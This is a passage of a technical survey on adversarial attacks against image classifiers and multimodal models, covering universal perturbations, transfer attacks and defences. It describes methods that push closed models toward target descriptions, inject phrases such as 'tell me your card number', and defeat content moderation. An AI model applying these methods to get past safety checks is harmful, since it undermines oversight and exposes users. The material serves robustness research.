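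The curvature account explains why random vectors from one subspace work and why there are so many different universal perturbations, but not why most images end up with the same few labels. The feature account explains the labels and why unrelated photographs are good enough to compute the perturbation, but not why a network has such patterns. The accounts also imply different results when an attacker reverses the perturbation's sign. If the boundary curves around the images, $-v$ should work about as well as $v$. If $v$ works because it contains the features of a sea lion, there is no reason to expect $-v$ to work as well. Comparing the two signs on several networks would therefore help show which effect is stronger.

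### Gradient descent and singular vectors

The original algorithm is slow because it handles one image at a time. Most later attacks use gradients to optimise a chosen quantity, as in training a network. They differ in what they optimise and which images they need.

The most direct method is gradient descent on the average loss. For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average over training images of

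$$\max\Big(Z_y(x+v)-\max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x+v),\; -c\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $y$ is the true label and $c$ is a chosen margin. The expression falls as the best wrong class catches up with the true one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by $c$. An image that the perturbation already fools by a safe margin therefore has no further influence, and the optimiser can work on the rest. At each step the method takes a small batch of images, computes the average gradient, updates $v$ and rescales it to fit the budget. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, it fooled VGG-16 on 94.3% of images, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm.

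Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, instead try to disturb a hidden layer as much as possible, on the assumption that the disturbance will grow on its way to the output. For a small perturbation, the change in layer $i$ is approximately $J_i(x)v$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of every value in that layer with respect to every input value. They look for the $v$ that maximises

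$$\sum_{j} \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_\infty = 10,$$

with $q=10$. The $\ell_q$ norm raises the size of each entry to the power $q$, adds the results and takes the $q$-th root, so a large $q$ gives most weight to the largest changes. With $\ell_2$ norms in both places, the solution would be the first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. The idea resembles stacking the normals to the boundary, except that it uses a hidden layer and needs no labels.

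The matrix is too big to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would take up about 30 terabytes for an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images. They use the power method, which starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and then by its transpose, until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Standard deep-learning software can compute these products without storing the matrix.

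Their best perturbations, each computed from the same 64 images, had fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. They estimated that the original algorithm needed about 3,000 images to reach similar rates. Early layers gave the best results, and the perturbations looked like the patterns that activate edge detectors.

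The theory behind the method is less well supported than its results, because the fooling rate depends on more than how strongly a perturbation disturbs a layer. On VGG-16, the maximum amplification at one layer was more than five times that at another, but the fooling rates were 50% and 52%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many input values the perturbation may change.

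### Data-free attacks and generator networks

An attacker may have a copy of the network but none of its training images. For this case, Mopuri and colleagues published an attack called Fast Feature Fool in 2017. As Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, describe it, the attack feeds the network the perturbation alone and minimises

$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(v),$$

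where $\bar{l}_i(v)$ is the average output of layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers. Minimising this makes all the layers as active as possible, in the hope that the excess activity will drown out the features of any image to which the attacker later adds $v$. The method fooled VGG-16 on 47.1% of images. A later attack by Mopuri and colleagues, Ask, Acquire, and Attack, first uses the network itself to synthesise an artificial image for each class and then computes the perturbation on those. Its rate on VGG-16 was 71.6%.

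Zhang and colleagues' version with COCO photographs reached 92.2%. They call it data-free too, because it uses real photographs but none of the network's original training images. Since photographs are easy to obtain, a defender gains little by keeping the training set secret.

Hayes and Danezis trained a second network to produce universal perturbations. This generator turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, which they scale to the budget and add to training images. The loss compares the score of the original class with that of the highest-scoring other class, much as in the direct method, and penalises the perturbation's size. The gradient passes through the attacked network but updates only the generator. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, VGG-19's error rate on held-out images was 84.6% with this method and 82.3% with the original algorithm in the same test.

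That improvement is small, but a trained generator can produce many different perturbations. To stop a generator from repeating the same perturbation, another method, NAG, adds a diversity loss to the loss that rewards fooling the network. Chaubey and colleagues explain that the diversity loss rewards the generator when two of its perturbations, added to the same image, lead to different activations inside the network.

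The following fooling rates, in per cent, come from the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues. All are for ImageNet networks and a budget of 10 brightness levels.

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Singular vectors | 64 from ImageNet | 52.0 | 60.0 | – |
| Generator network (NAG) | ImageNet | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
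| Gradient descent on the average loss | ImageNet | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
| Gradient descent on the average loss | COCO | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| Ask, Acquire, and Attack | synthetic | 71.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The survey collected these figures from different papers, and a later rerun of the original algorithm on ResNet-152 was more than 25 points below its published rate. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Direct gradient descent leads by a convincing margin on the VGG networks, and it is also simpler than training a generator.

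Class-selective perturbations need a second loss that penalises errors on the classes the attacker wants to leave alone. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, this loss protected those classes only partly. According to the survey, attacking only some classes is stealthier, because users soon notice a system that misclassifies everything.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent work on universal perturbations has turned to models that take both images and text. These models often output sentences, so researchers can no longer measure an attack's success by whether the label changes. The models may also take several images at once, with the attacker controlling only some of them.

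*LAMP* addresses the second problem. An attacker might post perturbed advertisements on a web page without knowing which other images the model will process with them. The method uses 17,000 training samples and one openly available model, Mantis-CLIP, to compute two fixed perturbations with a budget of 12/255, which the attacker adds to two of the images in an input. One part of the loss lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another, which the paper calls "contagious", makes the model's internal representations of the clean images and the text draw more heavily on those of the perturbed images. A third makes the attack depend less on where the perturbed images appear in the sequence.

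Across seven models and five sets of questions, LAMP's success rate averaged 75.8%, against 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Six of the seven models were not used to compute the perturbations. The success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that lead to wrong answers. Both figures may therefore include mistakes the models would have made anyway, so LAMP's lead over earlier attacks is more informative than the rate itself. Using two perturbations instead of one helped considerably, but adding more made little difference.

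*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) presents HRA, a method that attacks images and text together. It mainly targets models that match photographs with captions. HRA adds the same perturbation to every photograph and replaces one word in every caption with the same substitute. It computes the image perturbation by combining the current gradient with the previous one and with gradients estimated a few steps ahead, which is meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. It chooses the substitute word by trying candidates in many captions and ranking them by how much they change the model's representation.

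The researchers computed the attack on one version of CLIP and tested it on other models. The attack succeeded if the correct match no longer came first. On ALBEF, which has a different design, it succeeded in 41.0% of searches that started from a photograph and 70.3% of searches that started from a caption. Without the word swap, these rates fell to 20.3% and 21.2%. Without the image perturbation, they were 22.7% and 58.0%. Most of the success in searches that started from a caption therefore came from changing one word.

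The strongest version of HRA is harder to interpret as a universal attack because it replaces the most important word in each caption, so the inserted word is fixed but its position depends on the input. If that word is "dog" in "a dog on a beach", replacing it also removes the information a person would need to find the right photograph, so the model's failure is not clearly a mistake. A version that replaces a random word is closer to the usual definition of a universal attack, and it succeeded for 32.2% and 57.7% of searches on ALBEF.

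The image perturbation had a smaller effect on captioning. It lowered the BLIP model's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, from 131.4 to 106.6.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tested how often a universal attack can make a model output a particular sentence, which neither of the attacks above tries to do. They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they optimised a single image to make several models output it in response to any of 60 harmless questions, so "universal" here means across questions. Because these images do not look like photographs, they used an existing network to convert each one into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots.

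They asked four models questions about the clean and perturbed versions and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The perturbation changed 66.4% of the answers by a measure of text similarity, which also counts rewording. A language model acting as judge found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the target phrase, and only 2 contained the phrase or a very close variant. In one of these, the model described a screenshot of program code as a web browser and produced the target address. In a more typical partial success, a model described a scanned bill as containing an "account number" when the target was "card number".

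Changed answers were about 60 to 90 times as common as answers with any target content, depending on the measure of change. The method probably explains some of this gap. Liu and Lao acknowledge that the conversion step partly erases the target phrase, and they cite earlier attacks that did control a model's output when the optimised image went to the model directly. Their result shows that disruption is not evidence of control, but it does not set an upper limit on how much control an attacker could achieve. It also contrasts with results for image classifiers, where a universal perturbation can often force one chosen label out of 1,000, far fewer options than there are possible sentences.

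One of the four models, BLIP-2, showed no measurable change in any of its 2,205 pairs, although Liu and Lao had included it when optimising the images. The similarity measure showed a change in nearly every answer from the other three models. BLIP-2 shrinks each image to half its width and height and then compresses it into 32 vectors before its language part uses it, which may remove the perturbation. The conversion step may instead have removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2. Testing the optimised images on BLIP-2 without conversion would help to distinguish these explanations, but Liu and Lao did not do this.

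### Training against universal perturbations

The obvious defence is to train the network on images that contain universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

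Their curvature account suggests a reason. If a whole subspace of directions can fool the network, ten perturbations cover very little of it, so a network that resists those ten remains vulnerable to others. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the simpler explanation that the perturbations stayed fixed while the network changed. Ordinary adversarial training computes new perturbations against the current network at every step.

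Doing the same for universal perturbations means solving

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta,\,x+v,\,y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $J$ is the training loss. Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. That makes it a stricter requirement. If one perturbation fools the network on a cat and another fools it on a bus, but none fools it on both, the worst case is two errors with image-specific perturbations and one error with a universal perturbation. A network that resists image-specific perturbations therefore also resists universal ones, but it usually pays for this with lower accuracy on clean images. Training against universal perturbations alone should cost less accuracy.

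Computing a good universal perturbation at every training step is slow. If the attack takes $N$ steps, training can take $N+1$ times as long. According to the survey, shared adversarial training, which Mummadi and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes universal perturbations during training and needs about 20 times as much computation as normal training. Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids most of the extra computation by updating a single perturbation together with the network. Benz and colleagues extended this method in 2021 by keeping a separate perturbation for each class, because universal perturbations do not affect all classes equally. The survey reports that this improved robustness by a large margin.

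Other defences leave the classifier unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, trained one network to remove universal perturbations from images and a separate detector to recognise perturbed inputs. Defences that look for suspicious series of queries are poorly suited to universal attacks, because the attacker can compute the perturbation elsewhere. *LAMP* reports success rates of 70.2% and 69.2% against two such defences, compared with 73.4% without them on the same model and questions.

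These methods can show only that a network resists the attacks someone has tried, whereas certified training aims to prove that it resists every attack within a set limit. A simple way to do this is to track a range of inputs through the network. Suppose a score is $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is 0.5, $x_2$ is 0.2 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The score then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Because it is always positive, no attack within the limit can change a decision that depends on its sign. In a deep network the ranges widen from layer to layer, and often become too wide to prove anything unless training has kept them narrow.

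Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted this approach to universal attacks in a method called CITRUS. They call a perturbation $k$-common if it fools the network on at least $k$ inputs. A perturbation that works on only one image is no use as a universal attack, so the network doesn't need to resist it. They proved that if the worst universal perturbation is $k$-common, the loss it causes is at most the average of each image's worst loss over all $k$-common perturbations. Larger values of $k$ give tighter bounds, but computing the best value is infeasible in practice, and Xu and Singh chose $k=2$.

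Finding all the 2-common perturbations would still take too long, so CITRUS approximates them within each training batch. It computes an image-specific perturbation for every image and adds it to all the other images in the batch. It then propagates a small range of inputs around each perturbed image through the network and trains the network to classify the whole range correctly. CITRUS differs from ordinary certified training in leaving out each image's own perturbation, which gives the network more freedom to fit clean images.

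In tests on CIFAR-10 and other small-image datasets, CITRUS had up to 10.3% higher accuracy on clean images than earlier certified training methods. Xu and Singh also compared it with universal adversarial training on the accuracy that a verifier could guarantee under any universal perturbation within the budget. This was 35.62% for CITRUS and 1.51% for universal adversarial training. The second figure is so low because universal adversarial training does nothing to keep the ranges narrow, so the verifier could prove almost nothing about the network. The network's actual accuracy under attack may be higher.

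## How researchers raise, measure and resist transfer

An attack that fools the surrogate more often than another can still transfer less well. In Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time, and FGSM fooled it 49.2% of the time. But on VGG-16, the I-FGSM examples succeeded only 36.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the FGSM examples.

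The usual explanation is that I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate, much as a universal perturbation can overfit to its training images. With each step, the perturbation follows the surrogate's gradient more closely, including details that other networks do not share. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot fit these details.

Perturbation size probably contributes too. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, here 16 brightness levels. I-FGSM took ten steps of 1.6 levels, so a pixel value whose slope kept changing sign moved back and forth and ended well inside the budget. I-FGSM's perturbations are therefore smaller overall, and smaller perturbations transfer less. Wang and colleagues do not report the perturbation sizes, so their figures do not show how much of the 18-point gap on VGG-16 comes from overfitting.

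An attack can have a high success rate on the surrogate and still transfer well. The strongest attack in the benchmark fools ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images and VGG-16 on 98.8%.

### Six families of methods

Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred published attacks into six families and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. ResNet-50 was the only surrogate unless a method needed others. The test models were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), five defences and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut an image into patches and combine information across them.

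Gradient-based methods change how the attacker uses the gradient at each step. The most widely used change is momentum, which the attack MI-FGSM adds to I-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Here $g_t$ is a running total of past gradients and $\mu$ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, gives every gradient the same weight. Suppose the slopes for one pixel value over three steps are 3, 2 and −1. I-FGSM raises the value twice and then lowers it. With $\mu=1$, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM raises it all three times, despite the negative third slope, which may be specific to the surrogate. Momentum increased success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. It also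 keeps pixel values moving in one direction, so part of the gain may again come from larger perturbations.

Later gradient methods also take into account the area around the current image. VMI-FGSM averages the gradient over random nearby points and reached 70.8% on VGG-16. MEF, the strongest of the family at 95.3%, searches for a region where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby point. If the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, an image on a plateau is more likely to keep its effect than one on a narrow peak.

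Input transformations make the perturbation work on many altered versions of the image. As Gu and colleagues formulate it, the attacker maximises the average loss over random transformations $T$:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(\theta,\,T(x+v),\,y)\big].$$

DIM, the first method of this kind, randomly resizes and pads the image at each step with probability $p$. Gu and colleagues report that transfer improves as $p$ rises, while success on the surrogate falls only slightly. SIM averages gradients over copies of the image with the pixel values divided by powers of 2. The reasoning is that if a transformation barely changes the loss, the transformation and the network together act as a second network, so the attacker gets an ensemble from only one surrogate.

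These methods can also raise an attack's success rate against some victims and lower it against others. TIM looks for perturbations that still work when the image is shifted, and approximates this by blurring the gradient. Compared with MI-FGSM, it lowered the success rate against the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 19.0% but raised it against the defence DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations of the input, was the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark.

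A third family replaces the training loss with another objective, usually one defined on the network's intermediate features. FIA hides random parts of the image and averages the gradient with respect to each feature $H_k$. A feature with a large average gradient $\bar\Delta_k$ matters to the true class whichever parts are hidden. FIA then looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\sum_k \bar\Delta_k\, H_k(x+v),$$

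which suppresses the features that count most towards the correct answer. It reached 71.2% on VGG-16. BFA, which treats features that support the class differently from those that oppose it, reached 94.1%.

Model-related methods alter the surrogate or the way gradients pass through it. Each block of ResNet-50 adds a correction $f(z)$ to its input $z$, so in one dimension the block's slope is $1+f'(z)$. The attack SGM shrinks $f'(z)$ when it computes the gradient, without changing the network's predictions, and reached 73.2% on VGG-16. DRA reached 96.8% by fine-tuning the surrogate so that its gradients match the directions in which images of each class become more common in the data.

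Ensemble methods attack several surrogates at once, as Liu and colleagues did in 2016. Plain averaging over the four convolutional networks fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. MBA, which obtains many slightly different surrogates from one fine-tuning run, raised the average to 71.0%.

The last family of methods trains a generator network that produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Unlike the generators for universal perturbations, this network takes the image as input. LTP trains its generator to make the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image as different as possible from those for the clean image.

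The table gives success rates in per cent for I-FGSM and for each family's best attack, meaning the one with the highest average across all the test models.

| Family | Attack | VGG-16 | Average over the four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | I-FGSM | 36.5 | 12.3 |
| Gradient | MEF | 95.3 | 81.6 |
| Input transformation | OPS | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Altered objective | BFA | 94.1 | 73.5 |
| Model-related | DRA | 96.8 | 82.0 |
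| Ensemble | MBA | – (surrogate) | 71.0 |
| Generator | LTP | 99.8 | 78.9 |

Wang and colleagues warn against ranking the families by such figures, because an attacker can combine methods from different families. The averages also hide large differences between transformers. LTP fooled Visformer on 98.4% of images but ViT on only 53.5%.

Targeted transfer has also improved. In 2016, targeted examples made on one surrogate almost never produced the chosen label on another network. In the benchmark, L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate and produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 93.6% for Visformer and 41.5% for ViT. Its perturbations were also smaller than those used in 2016.

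### Gains that disappear under equal settings

Several published methods did worse in the benchmark than older ones. Of the 21 gradient methods that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM, ten had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM, and three of those also scored below MI-FGSM, the simple momentum attack. Among input transformations, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock had lower averages than DIM, the first method in the family. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to earlier comparisons that left out strong baselines or compared a new input transformation only with gradient methods, which tend to be weaker.

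Equal settings here mean an equal number of steps, not equal computation. VMI-FGSM computes gradients at several extra points in every step, so a method that computes only one gradient per step can score lower than it and still be more efficient. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation attacks use, but they don't report this for the attacks they tested.

One of their conclusions also goes beyond their results. They state that ensemble methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform plain averaging, and cite four such methods. On the four transformers, which none of these methods used as surrogates, only one method beat plain averaging, by about a percentage point. Plain averaging reached 54.4%, while the four methods averaged between 39.7% and 55.3%.

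Smaller choices can also affect a measured transfer rate. Attack programs handle pixel values as fractions, but an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels. Steps of 1.6 levels often end between two whole levels, and saving the image rounds the values. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving adversarial examples as image files before testing them. They also recommend using the current published ResNet weights. These are more robust than the older ones, so an attack tested only on the older weights may look stronger than it is.

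### Image attacks on closed multimodal models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that answer questions about images but do not release their parameters. Attackers can still use open image encoders, such as those of CLIP, as surrogates. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content. With $k$ encoders and a target picture $x_t$, the basic attack looks for the perturbation that maximises

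$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(E_j(x+v),\,E_j(x_t)\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the attack transfers, the closed model describes the perturbed picture as if it were the target picture.

Three studies from 2026 extend this attack in different ways:

- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, also match features from intermediate layers, and start with a coarse version of the target picture before adding detail. They call their method PRAF-Attack.
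- Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, weaken the fine-grained part of the gradient, which they take to be specific to the surrogate. Their method is FRA-Attack.
- Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, match several late layers, use captions as well as pictures, and penalise perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. Their method is O-Attack.

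All three studies used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps in their main tests. The victim model described the perturbed picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Victim model | PRAF-Attack | FRA-Attack | O-Attack |
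|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 46.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 44.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 (listed as "Claude 4.6") | 72.9 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76.8 | – |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 67.4 (Flash) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 50.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | – | 80.9 (Flash-Lite preview) |

Nie and colleagues call the models they attacked "frontier" models, but in their list of model identifiers, "Gemini 3.1" is the Flash-Lite preview, a small and cheap version. They also report 85.7% for "Grok 4.3", but the list has Grok 4.1 Fast instead.

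Results are hard to compare across the studies because the same attack can score differently in each. All three tested an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, on GPT-5.4 and found success rates of 36.9%, 37.9% and 46.5%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan, Mao and colleagues measured a 62.9% success rate for M-Attack-V2, while Nie and colleagues measured 76.4%. Yuan, Mao and colleagues had switched off a step that gathers extra target pictures, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack beat M-Attack-V2 by 30.7 percentage points, PRAF-Attack beat it by 23.9 and FRA-Attack beat it by 6.6.

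Chance agreement does not explain these rates. In the tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, a weak earlier attack called COA had the same budget but succeeded on none of the six closed models, with average similarity ratings below 0.03. The stronger attacks therefore move the models' descriptions towards the target picture. Their success rates depend heavily on how similar the descriptions must be to count as a success.

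| Victim of PRAF-Attack | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 29.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

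The judge is instructed to rate descriptions of the same subject from 0.5 to 0.7 if they differ in perspective or lack details, and closely related descriptions from 0.8 to 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 17.7%. The choice of threshold can also change how the models rank. Gemini 2.5 looks more vulnerable than Claude 4.7 at 0.5 but less vulnerable at 0.6.

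In one example of partial success, Nie and colleagues perturbed a picture of a motorboat towards sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and Claude 4.6 described sheep in the back of a red truck with a boat on top. Both models reported the target animal, but their descriptions kept parts of the original picture. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for an attacker who only needs the model to report sheep, but the success rates at 0.8 or 0.9 are more relevant for an attacker who needs a faithful description of the target scene.

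O-Attack's average success rate across six commercial models fell from 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Increasing the number of altered views of the image per step from 3 to 10 raised the success rate from 71.7% to 81.4%, but it also increased the computation time from about 86 to about 245 seconds per image.

Momentum and multiple surrogates, both developed for image classifiers, remain important. When Yuan, Mao and colleagues removed momentum from FRA-Attack, its average success rate on three closed models fell from 60.0% to 38.0%. When they used one CLIP encoder as the surrogate instead of three, FRA-Attack succeeded on 6% of images for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude and 14% for Gemini. O-Attack's average success rate fell less, from 81.4% with three surrogates to 60.0% with one.

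Reasoning before answering does not reliably protect the victim model. Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason before they answer, and attack success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. In Nie and colleagues' test on GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised O-Attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. A plausible reason is that the perturbation distorts the model's representation of the image before reasoning begins, and the model then reasons from that distorted representation.

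The attack can also defeat content moderation. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained particular kinds of unsafe content. The attack cut the share that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. This is the clearest evidence that the attacks have practical consequences, because the measure does not depend on the similarity threshold.

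### Defences against transfer and their cost

The five defences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark work in three ways. AT is an adversarially trained network. RS, or randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The other three try to clean the image before it is classified. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove perturbations, while DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model, the kind that generates images, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The table gives each defence's error rate, in per cent, against adversarial examples that four attacks made using ResNet-50.

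| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

A defence that works well against a weak attack can fail almost completely against a strong one. HGD made errors on 5.9% of the I-FGSM examples and 98.1% of the OPS examples. The adversarially trained network made far more errors against the weak attack, many of them ordinary mistakes, but its error rate rose much less as the attacks improved.

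Targeted attacks give a cleaner test because ordinary mistakes rarely produce the attacker's chosen label. L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network and 2.9% against DiffPure. OPS was an exception, producing the target label on 45.2% of images for the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% for the undefended VGG-16. This odd pattern needs replication before anyone concludes that targeted attacks now defeat adversarial training.

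In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a large network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3% but made it resistant to PGD examples transferred from a normally trained copy, which reduced its accuracy only to 86.0%. Examples from a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, so the protection depends on which surrogate model the attacker uses.

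Training a network on its own adversarial examples can also make it seem more robust than it is. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that a network trained on its own single-step examples learns to make those examples weak and remains vulnerable to examples from other networks. They added examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network being trained cannot weaken those by distorting its own gradients. On ImageNet, this lowered clean accuracy by roughly two percentage points or less and gave strong protection against the transfer attacks of the time, though later attacks substantially reduced that protection.

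Purification doesn't require retraining the model, which makes it attractive for large multimodal models. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested JPEG compression and DiffPure on four open models. PRAF-Attack's average success rate fell from 88.6% to 70.1% with JPEG compression and to 42.7% with DiffPure. The older M-Attack's rate fell from 60.7% to 40.8% with JPEG compression and to 13.8% with DiffPure. DiffPure blocked about half of the stronger attack's successes and more than three quarters of the weaker one's. The study does not report how much purification harmed the models' descriptions of clean pictures. For image classification, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports about 68% accuracy on clean ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, which normally scores about 76%.

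A defender who guards only against transfer attacks can give up less accuracy on clean images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker relies on public models, since training a good private surrogate is expensive. They trained the defended network on adversarial examples transferred from a few public models, then tested it with examples from 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, the network kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was 78%, 2 points below that of an undefended network.

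PubDef achieves this by defending against a narrower threat. It does not aim to stop attackers who have the defended network's parameters or a private surrogate. Its results cover attacks available in 2023, before OPS and some of the other strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark existed. A defender can add new attacks to the training data but has to retrain the network each time.

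## Why adversarial examples transfer and when they do not

Two networks often make the same mistake on the same altered image, even when they start from different random weights and train on different photographs. Researchers have offered four main explanations. The networks may respond to similar linear directions, the regions where they make errors may overlap, their gradients may point the same way, or they may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. These explanations are compatible and partly equivalent, but they rest on different experiments, and some are more useful than others for predicting transfer before an attack.

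### Similar linear directions

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account of adversarial examples to explain transfer. In a linear model, any perturbation that points even partly along the gradient of the loss causes an error if it is large enough. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and an example from such a region is likely to fool a second model too. To explain why models often assign the same wrong label, they proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. Training that classifier on different samples of the data gives nearly the same weights, because learning algorithms generalise.

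They tested this by making adversarial digits against a deep network and running them through two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

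The 30-point gap supports the linear account. But even the RBF network agreed with the deep network far more often than the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, though they accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. The agreement may also arise because some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy for any model to confuse.

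### Overlapping regions of error

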